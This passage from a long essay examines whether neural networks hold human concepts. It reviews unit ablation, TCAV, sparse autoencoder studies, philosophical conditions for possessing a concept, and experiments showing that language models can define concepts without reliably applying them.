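But single units make poor detectors. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) counted units' hits and false alarms. Earlier researchers had called a unit a lamp detector if lamps appeared in most of the 60 pictures that activated it most. That test ignores lamps that barely activate the unit, and other objects that activate it slightly less than the top 60 pictures do. The most selective units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, missed many instances of their object, responded to many other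 things, or both. Unit 150 probably has the same problem. If its error rate is the same for airplanes and for everything else, it misses 14.4% of airplanes and responds to 14.4% of other images. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so it would raise about 84 false alarms for every airplane it found.

However, training had evidently aligned some units with human concepts, so the matches are not just chance. When Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserved all the information, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But a network does not need this alignment to classify well, because the next layer could undo the rotation and leave accuracy unchanged.

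### Removing the units

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off units in a scene classifier one at a time to test what each one contributes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The largest loss was 50 points, for waterfalls, when they removed a unit that responds to waterfalls.

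Freiesleben puts the average loss for a class at around 8% and considers this small. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at recognising airplanes. Nobody measured this, though, and losses grow as more units are removed. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

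The 2020 study of VGG-16 found an even stronger effect. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. With only those 20 units kept, accuracy was still 77.7%.

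So recognition of a class can depend heavily on a few units, but this does not show that the "snow" unit functions as the concept of snow. The researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced recognition of the class, not by their labels. To test Freiesleben's condition, they would have to identify all the "snow" units in advance, remove them, and check that the network gets worse only where snow matters.

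The same study came closer to such a test with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units cut the tree area in the pictures by more than half and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. Changing these units therefore affects the object they are named after, in ways that fit some of its relations to other things. Freiesleben also thinks that generators are more likely than classifiers to represent concepts, because making a picture requires more information about what is in it.

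### Why one unit responds to cats and cars

Network dissection can find only the concepts on its list. Activation maximisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues used in 2017, doesn't require a list. It starts with an arbitrary picture and changes the pixels in small steps to make a chosen unit as active as possible, much as an attacker raises the score of a wrong label. The result can resemble an adversarial example, so the researchers add constraints that make it look more natural. A person then decides what the picture shows.

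The method's results can depend on the starting picture and the constraints. For one unit, the method produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Freiesleben adds that people tend to see familiar things in ambiguous pictures, and that the method does not test how the unit affects the network's output.

Units with such mixed responses are common, and superposition may explain them. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent cats, boats and cars. It could represent a cat by the activity (1, 0), a boat by (0, 1) and a car by (0.7, 0.7). Each of the three would have its own direction, but the first unit would respond to both cats and cars, which are unrelated. A faint cat and a faint boat in the same picture, at 0.7 each, would also produce the same activity as a car. This rarely matters if cats and boats seldom appear together, so the layer can represent three things with two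 units.

If networks do this on a large scale, a concept may correspond to a direction, which is a particular combination of activity across many units. Searching one unit at a time could then miss the concept.

### Finding a direction from examples

Been Kim and colleagues proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018 as a way to find directions in a network's activity that correspond to human concepts. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, for example, a researcher collects pictures with stripes and random pictures without them. She runs them through the network, records the activity of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The concept vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the side with the striped pictures. She then takes the layer's activity *h* for a picture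 of a zebra, adds a small multiple of the vector to get *h* + ε*v*, and checks whether the score for "zebra" rises. If it rises for many pictures of zebras, the network's answer is sensitive to that direction.

The method partly tests both of Freiesleben's conditions, since the linear classifier must separate the examples and the added vector must affect the answer. Kim and colleagues found, for instance, that one network associated aprons with women. Freiesleben accepts such results as evidence that networks learn some human concepts, but not as evidence that single units store those concepts.

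But the examples may have more in common than the researcher intended. Freiesleben imagines someone looking for "basketball" by comparing pictures with basketballs to pictures without them, where the basketballs are the only orange things in either set. A direction for orange would separate the two sets perfectly, and the researcher would call it "basketball". She could prevent this by adding oranges and pumpkins to the set without basketballs, but only if she had thought of colour. This is the same problem as the snow behind the wolves, except that it affects the test instead of the network.

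TCAV also cannot find a concept for which people have no examples. If a network recognises sweaters by a texture that nobody has noticed, nobody can collect pictures with and without it. Other methods can find such concepts, and researchers have used one to extract new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero.

### How sparse autoencoders separate the mixture

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without examples of any concept. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity, *x*, from a few items on a long list of directions. Researchers usually call these directions features, but "components" avoids confusion with the features of a picture. The rebuilt activity is

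*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a component and each *z* is the amount of it, which is zero for most components. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises using a lot of components, and λ determines how strongly. In the example with two units, an autoencoder could describe a car as 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a boat, for a total of 1.4, or as 1 of a separate car component. The second description has a smaller penalty, so if cars are common, the autoencoder should learn a component for them. In practice, the list often has dozens of times more components than the layer has units.

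This formula has no term for human understanding. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an autoencoder can meet all the usual mathematical requirements without finding components that people understand.

### Do the same components come back?

Autoencoders trained on the same network can find different concepts, which suggests that the network has no one true list of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 components on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their components.

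Later results are more favourable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 components each on GPT-2, an older, smaller language model. On average, a component reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable components were active less often, and removing them made little difference to GPT-2's predictions. Many responded to fragments of words or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. The unstable components covered much the same region of the layer's activity in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same information in different ways.

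Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They show mathematically that if a layer's activity is a sum of a few basic components, larger autoencoders should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Their analogy is a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. She could invent the word "sidewalktree", but she would then need a second word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" serve her better. They tested the theory on two large models that turn text into lists of numbers. As it predicts, about 70% of the components in autoencoders with some 4,000 components had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

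The theory may also partly explain the poor result for Llama, because a very long list includes many rare components, which are harder to recover. But a stable component is not necessarily a human concept. The faint patterns behind many adversarial examples also recur across networks, and people hardly use them.

An autoencoder can also miss most of the directions present in the activity it is trained on. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. This fits the order Peng and colleagues predict, but it also means that an autoencoder's failure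 to find a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### Do the components do anything?

There is some evidence that components in vision networks have coherent meanings and effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that components found in CLIP were much more likely than its original units to respond to a single kind of thing, on a benchmark based on a large user study. Changing these components also changed what a language model connected to CLIP wrote about a picture. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that changing components altered a network's behaviour in the expected way. CLIP's components applied across visual styles, while those of DINOv2, which learned without text, were more tied to one style. But people still had to search by hand for components worth changing.

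Korznikov and colleagues doubt that such tests are demanding enough. They compared ordinary autoencoders for language models with versions in which they fixed or restricted part of the autoencoder at random values. If high scores require meaningful components, these versions should score much lower.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Components that can be explained in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
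| Finding known concepts with a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Partly random components can still learn a considerable amount. In one version of the experiment, each component could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction. The experiment therefore shows that good scores on these tests are not enough to prove that the trained components are meaningful, though it does not show that they are meaningless.

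Autoencoders can also be compared with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's activity with labelled examples, like the one in TCAV. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) concludes that the previously reported advantages of autoencoders over probes disappear when the probes are well designed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known answers, and probes scored 0.974 while the best autoencoder scored about 0.88, on a scale that combines misses and false alarms. These results matter most to someone who already knows which concept to look for, because a probe cannot reveal a concept that nobody has thought of. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

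Researchers can also easily give a component the wrong name. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for the parts of a picture that cause a component to become active. These often differ from the parts where it is active, because transformers mix information from across the picture. One component seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name.

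Measures of how understandable components are do not agree either. Chiaburu and colleagues used language models to describe what activates a component in some pictures, then to predict from that description where it would be active in others. They checked the method with a user survey. The resulting scores did not correlate with the standard measures, which also did not correlate with each other.

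### Human concepts or wishful thinking?

Olah and colleagues (2020) drew the boldest conclusion from this kind of work. They argued that single units store separate concepts, and that networks combine these much as in logical reasoning, for example by building a car detector from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. They also suggested that any network has to develop certain concepts to do certain tasks. Bau and colleagues similarly interpreted their scene classifier as breaking a hard problem into simpler ones, such as finding snow and mountains. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that networks are more interpretable than people had thought.

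Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos think much of this research relies too heavily on intuition and offers too few falsifiable hypotheses. They also think networks spread information across many units. In one experiment, they added a loss term that discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes. According to Freiesleben, who shares their view, discouraging selectivity sometimes improved performance, while encouraging it made performance worse. He also warns of confirmation bias, since people who look for human concepts with methods that can return only human concepts are likely to find some. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and still got plausible explanations of the components.

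In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) says he thinks networks learn some relations between concepts, such as that airplanes are a sign of both hangars and airfields. But he doubts that current methods can reliably identify the concepts themselves. The concept a network uses may be missing from the researchers' list. Even if the part of an image the network responds to exactly matches the part people label "airplane", the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars instead.

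The objections to single units are strong, but they do not rule out concepts spread over many units, a possibility Räz and Freiesleben both allow. But confirmation bias is as much of a risk with directions as with units. Räz suggests checking whether independent methods find the same concept, and testing the methods on artificial data with labels for the intermediate concepts. Some researchers avoid the search by building networks around named concepts from the start.

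In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did something close to what Räz had proposed. They first matched the components of autoencoders for CLIP and DINOv2 to attributes that people had marked in pictures, such as a bird's striped belly. One attribute could match several components, because autoencoders often split a concept into parts. Then they made pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute and checked whether the matching components switched on or off as expected. Using more components per attribute improved the match across ordinary pictures, but the components tended to respond less reliably when only the attribute changed. Some components that seemed to stand for an attribute were probably responding to something that usually accompanies it.

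## What would it take for a network to possess a concept?

Suppose researchers found a component that switched on for every striped belly and nothing else, and influenced the network's answers as it should. Some philosophers would conclude that the network had the concept of a striped belly. Others would say it only had an excellent detector, since an automatic door also responds reliably to people and hardly anyone thinks it has the concept of a person.

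Philosophers have proposed several conditions for having a concept. They disagree about which are necessary, and a network can meet some but not others.

### Six conditions

The least demanding condition is reliable sorting, which means responding differently to things that fall under the concept and things that don't. Many psychologists who study animals use "concept" in roughly this way. By this standard, a good image classifier has hundreds of concepts, and even an automatic door has one.

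A stricter condition is abstraction beyond perceptual likeness. An animal that picks out birds by their beaks has only noticed something that birds visibly share. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes how the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels developed this condition from the case of Alex, a parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied. Alex could tell whether two objects were the same or different in a respect such as colour or shape, even with objects he had never seen and colours that were new to the test. Two red things match in colour, and so do two green things, but the pairs do not look alike, so a shared appearance cannot explain his success. Newen and Bartels think that an animal with a concept of red also needs a concept of another colour, and concepts of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square,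 which it can combine with the colours. They call this a minimal semantic net.

Many philosophers also require that a system be able to use a concept when the object is absent. A frog that snaps only at flies in front of it may just be reacting to them. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that a wide range of animals do more than react, because they can represent things in distant places and find new routes to them.

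Free recombination is the condition philosophers discuss most. Gareth Evans stated it in 1982 as the generality constraint: anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Someone who can think that the wolf is hungry and the dog is tired can also think that the dog is hungry and the wolf is tired. Camp imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. Since the dog can put the same animal in different roles and different animals in the same role, it seems to have separate concepts for the animals and the roles. Camp also distinguishes a weak way of meeting the constraint from a strong one. An animal that knows green fruit and blue bugs meets it weakly if it can represent a blue fruit only when it sees one, and strongly if it can form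 the combination by itself and act on it.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar idea, systematicity, to argue against neural networks. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". A mind that builds thoughts from reusable parts, as a sentence is built from words, is bound to have this ability. A network could learn one of the two without the other, so if it happened to learn both, its design would not explain why. Defenders of networks reply that a network can learn reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this reply and argued that such a network would merely be the hardware for a system of symbols.

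A network may also need to connect a concept to others by inference, such as from "wolf" to "animal" and "eats meat". Andy Clark thought a fixed stock of inferences was not enough. He thought a system must be able to apply its way of solving a problem to new cases and also adapt it to new kinds of problems.

The last condition is that the system's use of the concept must be governed by norms, so that some uses are mistakes and not just unusual. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong. But he has the ordinary concept of arthritis, not a private one that covers thighs, because he means by the word what doctors mean and would accept their correction. The example also shows that the conditions need not be met in strict order, since the patient meets the last one even though some of his inferences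 about arthritis are faulty.

### How three kinds of system compare

The table applies these conditions to a standard image classifier, a vision-language model and a text-only language model. The entries are rough, and several are open to dispute.

| Condition | Image classifier | Vision-language model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sorting | Yes, for familiar kinds of picture | Yes, for familiar kinds of picture | Yes, for words and descriptions |
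| Abstraction beyond likeness | Partly | Largely | Largely |
| Use when the object is absent | No | Yes, in text | Yes, if its words refer to objects at all |
| Free recombination | No | In text, less reliably in pictures | Mostly |
| Web of inferences | A few links | Many, with gaps | Many, with gaps |
| Norms of correct use | Only those of its engineers | Disputed | Disputed |

The classifier does worst, mainly because of what its designers built it to do. It computes nothing until it receives a picture, so it cannot use a category when the object is absent. It has labels for wolves and dogs, but it cannot represent that the wolf is chasing the dog rather than the dog chasing the wolf.

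Vision-language models can easily write about unusual combinations, such as a five-legged dog, but they seem to find them harder in pictures. In the counting experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues, which required such combinations, the models failed about half the time. A model may therefore meet Evans's constraint in words and still fail to apply the same combination to a picture.

Language models draw an enormous number of inferences but sometimes miss obvious ones. According to the thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a model may judge "a person breathing" plausible but "a dentist breathing" implausible. Someone who knew that dentists are people would be very unlikely to make this mistake, though they might hesitate because they wondered why they were being asked.

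Norms are the hardest condition to test. A language model will usually change how it uses a word when a user corrects it, as Burge's patient would. But if it changed its usage just as readily in response to mistaken corrections, it would be following the last speaker instead of a standard. The classifier does not even respond to corrections once training is over. Its engineers still count some of its answers as errors, but nothing in the network depends on whether an answer is correct.

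### Abstraction without magic

Philosophers such as John Locke held that people get general ideas from experience, by keeping what several things have in common and leaving out how they differ. They never explained how a mind could do this. Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that convolutional networks supply the missing mechanism. The argument has two premises:

1. To abstract is to keep what examples share and discard the differences that do not matter.
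2. Convolutional networks do this, because they detect a pattern in many positions and then discard the exact position.

Much of the discarding happens in max-pooling units, which pass on only the strongest of several neighbouring responses. If four neighbouring units that detect the same edge respond with 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the pooling unit passes on 0.9. It would pass on the same number if the edge were slightly further left, so the next layer receives information about whether there is an edge but not about exactly where it is. Over many layers, the network can also discard larger differences, such as those between a chair seen from the front and from the side.

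Buckner concludes that such networks perform the kind of abstraction the empiricists described but, as Freiesleben notes, does not say whether the resulting abstractions are human concepts. The experiments on texture and local shape suggest that a network may discard differences that people would keep. The argument also does not carry over directly to transformers, because it relies on max-pooling, which they mostly do not use. Buckner's later view, as summarised in Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner*, is that intelligence requires several general faculties working together, so abstraction would be only part of what a mind needs.

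Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, starts from a deliberately undemanding account of what it takes to have a concept. A system must be able to recognise at least some of the things that fall under the concept and must represent some inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. It does not need consciousness or mental states. Networks can plainly recognise instances. They also seem to learn intermediate categories that they use for several labels, such as fur and paws for both cats and dogs, and Räz counts these as inferential relations that nobody programmed in. If both points are right, networks can have concepts, although researchers may be unable to tell which ones.

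Whether a classifier possesses the concept "cat" depends largely on whether its link between fur and "cat" counts as an inference. The link runs in one direction, from activity for fur to a higher score for "cat". A person can also reason in the other direction and expect a cat hidden in a basket to have fur. Räz's account requires only some inferential relations, so a one-way link may be enough. Someone who thinks inference requires being able to use the same knowledge for different purposes would not count such a link as an inference.

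### Can likeness add up to a concept?

Jesse Lopes thinks Buckner is right about how these networks work and concludes that they cannot have concepts. He revives an objection that Edmund Husserl raised against the empiricists, and combines it with ideas from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose a network sees a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle. The red triangle is like the square in one respect and like the green triangle in another. The objection then runs as follows:

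1. A concept has the same content each time someone uses it. Otherwise, nobody could validly reason from "all triangles have three sides" and "this is a triangle" to "this has three sides".
2. A network that learns from likeness can only group things that resemble each other.
3. Things resemble each other in some respect, and saying which respect requires the concept of red or of triangle.
4. Grouping the groups does not help, since it yields only likenesses between likenesses, and so on without end.

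A network would therefore never get from "triangle-like" to "triangle". Quine called the objects of such loose groupings "half-entities", because there is no definite answer to whether one is the same as another. Lopes would still use networks to supply judgements of similarity to a separate system that has the tools of logic, including identity, negation and words like "all" and "some".

The third step is the weakest. A person describing the network's grouping has to specify in which respect the things are alike, but the network does not. Its weights can make it respond to triangles and ignore colour without representing what a triangle is, much as a coin-sorting machine separates coins by size without a concept of size. Lopes could answer that a steady response is still not a steady meaning. That seems right, but then the objection shows only that sorting isn't enough to possess a concept,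 which most philosophers already accept, and no longer shows that learning from likeness must fail.

The objection also has less force against language models. They use identity, negation and quantifiers constantly, and they learned to do so from examples. Researchers can test whether the models use them reliably enough.

### Concepts or stand-ins?

Boge takes a middle position. He thinks that networks lack concepts but develop what he calls functional concept proxies, which play only part of a concept's role. A proxy who votes for you at a company meeting fills only one of your roles. Similarly, part of a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks *T*, if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in *T* but fails to do so in at least one task outside *T*.

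Boge's evidence comes from a network that generates pictures. When Bau and colleagues switched off its tree units, trees went missing from the pictures, so those units functioned partly as a concept would. But other units in the same network produced meaningless vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching them off. Boge imagines the smudges appearing in bedrooms. No person would learn that smudges belong in a bedroom the way beds do. If the network treats smudges and beds alike, he argues, it is doubtful that either means anything to it. The simpler explanation is that it has learned which patterns of pixels go together.

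Boge has two more general reasons for caution. The first is that people sometimes reason with conscious images, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious. For instance, someone might imagine a triangle, stretch its sides and see that the angles still add up to the same amount. The second reason, which he gives more weight, is that people can keep enriching a concept. A biology student may begin a course knowing only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics", and later connect it to diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that training a network to minimise a single fixed loss can produce this flexibility.

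The smudges do not seem to prove much, because people also pick up pointless associations. Someone who always expects bad luck from black cats still has the concept of a cat. A more serious problem is that the definition does not clearly separate a proxy from a partly learned concept. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones also succeeds within one set of tasks and fails outside it. Boge would probably say that the child can extend what she knows, but the distinction would then depend entirely on flexibility.

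A classifier with fixed weights cannot connect its category to anything new without further training, but a language model can. If a user explains that a made-up word refers to a kind of wolf that eats only fish, the model can use the word sensibly for the rest of the conversation. It learned to do this largely by minimising a single loss, its error in predicting the next word, which is evidence against Boge's doubt about single objectives. He allows that attributing concepts to systems with several kinds of input may become much easier to defend.

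### Sharing concepts through language

The philosopher Patrick Butlin approaches the question through the purpose of a system. He argues that a chatbot could share human concepts, but that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not. The argument has four premises:

1. What a system represents depends on what it needs information about in order to do its job.
2. A medical chatbot whose job is to decide how urgently someone needs care would need information about skin and rashes. GPT-3's job was to continue a text in a likely way, so it needed information only about words.
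3. The medical chatbot would also do best with representations that recombine and work in the absence of their objects. It would have to represent swelling in an ankle or an abdomen, and consider shingles before the patient had mentioned it.
4. Someone who uses a public word and defers to others about its correct use can thereby share the concept that the word expresses, even with a poor understanding of it.

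Many philosophers draw the last premise from the case of the man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. A chatbot has never had a headache, so its understanding of headaches is incomplete in an unusual way, but Butlin thinks this doesn't rule out its having the concept. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from infancy, yet she certainly understood English.

Critics can question the second premise, since predicting the next word in a doctor's notes might be easier for a system that represented rashes as well as the word "rash". Butlin thinks a simpler explanation for GPT-3's correct answers to trivia questions is that true sentences are often common.

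The first premise has the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have the concept of skin, because one learned to predict text and the other to diagnose patients. Philosophers who accept this theory of representation are comfortable with that. Others will think that a difference in history cannot matter so much when the networks would behave identically.

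If the premises hold, the case for current systems is stronger than the case for GPT-3 was. Most assistants are now trained first to predict text and then on tasks such as writing programs that work, for which information about words alone may not be enough.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Whatever the right theory of concepts is, a system that has a concept should be able to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models that define a concept correctly can also apply it. The paper considers why exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

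Their framework treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept. A language model might have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ, the set of interpretations humans might have, so it could answer those questions correctly and still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

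"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. It used definitions as keystones, meaning questions that people would answer correctly only if they understood the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts that a model defined correctly, the paper then tested whether it could judge if an example was a true instance, produce an instance that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

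The models failed on 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 27% of examples, which is reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Requiring several correct judgements as well as the definition made later success only modestly more likely.

These rates show that a good definition was weak evidence of good use in those models. They do not show how people would have done, because Mancoridis and colleagues report no scores for people on the same tasks, though they give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some of the tasks were also hard to grade. For the psychological biases, models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which answers were right. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still disagree about such posts.

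### What newer models do

The models in that study are now old, and no direct repeat with 2026 models seems to exist. The closest study is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which uses coloured grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Normally, the solver only applies the rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* adds five other tasks: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

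The five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63 to 89% of 400 well-known puzzles in the normal way, but passed all five other tasks on only 21 to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tasks on 1 to 8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. To find out how much comes from switching between tasks, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five tasks. When it did each task once, it failed at least one of them 25.5% of the time. When it did the same task five times, it failed at least once 20.2% of the time. Most of the failures on these puzzles would therefore have occurred without switching tasks, which suggests general inconsistency more than a gap between knowing a rule and using it.

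They also report that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another task, the program's output matched that answer only about 21% of the time. Because this figure covers only wrong answers, which a correct program's output will normally not match, it is not a failure rate.

Open models are also inconsistent. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 grid puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten test grids for each puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The model seems to have grasped some rules firmly and many others only partly.

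The activity inside the model also matched the operation a puzzle required more closely than it matched the puzzle's concept, one of 16. In 73% of comparisons (chance is 50%), two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, had more similar activity than two that did not. For puzzles based on the same concept, the figure was 64.5%. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model relies on this activity when it answers.

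Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce valid and invalid examples of ordinary concepts from medicine, finance and other fields, and then to judge those examples in separate queries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 on average at recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 at recognising their own invalid ones. Their judgements matched their examples much of the time, but less often than one would expect of a person with a firm grasp of the concept.

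Consistency is not enough for having the right concept, though, because someone who misunderstands a concept can misunderstand it consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical errors that physicians had identified. The link held between models but not between concepts within one model, and the study covered only ten models.

The models tested in these studies were therefore still better at solving a problem than at using the underlying idea in other ways. The size of this gap is unknown for the strongest models of late 2026. It is also unknown for people, because none of the three studies gave them the whole set of tasks.

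### When does a mistake show that a concept is missing?

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A failure may come from a missing ability or from something that prevents the system from showing it. People who know what a haiku is, for example, sometimes miscount the syllables. Firestone therefore recommends placing the same limits on people and machines where possible, and otherwise giving each a form of the task that suits it. Researchers did neither when they gave people a fifth of a second to name a silhouette and set no such limit for large models.

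GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be a failure of performance. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, and a text-only model receives no audio. A person who has been deaf from birth may know what a rhyme is and still misjudge whether two words rhyme. This explanation does not work for failures in game theory, where everything that matters is in the text.

Models might also fail to apply concepts because they lack time to think. In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge their own examples and scored their disagreement with themselves on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is what guessing would produce. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09, so long reasoning isn't the only way to be consistent. DeepSeek-R1 also failed 52% of the editing tasks,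 more than most of the other models, so it still had trouble applying concepts despite the extra time to think.

The reverse danger is crediting a system with a competence it can never use. In the counting experiment, the models' activity contained evidence of the right number, but this evidence had too little influence on their answers. If better instructions or a little practice were enough for the models to use it, the problem would look like one of performance, but if only extensive retraining worked, it would be misleading to say that the models already knew the answer.

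Boge cites research on Alzheimer's disease that suggests a better test than any single error. Patients who lose a concept tend to fail with the same item in every task that depends on it, including naming, sorting and defining. An error is therefore stronger evidence of a missing concept if it persists after researchers remove the obvious obstacles and also appears in other tasks that share little except the concept. Models that define a concept well but apply it badly are hard to judge by this test. They have not lost the concept as a patient does, but they may only be reciting a definition they learned.

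### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Experiments could show whether a vision-language model uses the same part to name a wolf in a picture and to answer questions about what wolves eat. They could also show whether models' odd errors disappear when the task changes, and how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all of this. Räz and Boge cite much of the same evidence and agree that parts of networks do some of what concepts do. Räz requires only a few inferential relations and concludes that networks may have concepts. Boge requires flexibility and meaningful connections, and calls the same structures proxies. Neither predicts a result that would surprise the other. The question of whether an automatic door or a classifier has a concept is similar, since nobody disputes what either can do.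 In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no verdict. They credit language models with some understanding of language, and image recognition systems with what appears to be some understanding of objects and scenes.

Still, the choice of definition may not be arbitrary. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, argues that "concept" picks out a real kind of thing in the mind, which scientists can investigate. If so, research on people and animals could reveal which of the six abilities belong together and why, and some definitions would turn out to be better than others. Human adults normally have all six abilities, so there has been little need to decide which matter most. But a network can have some without the others. For example, a classifier can sort items without inferring much about them, and a language model can define a word without reliably applying it. The talk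 *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that these unfamiliar patterns of success and failure may reveal parts of human thought that earlier research mostly overlooked and that may be essential to what people mean by "concept".

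## Can a network pick up real categories that people lack?

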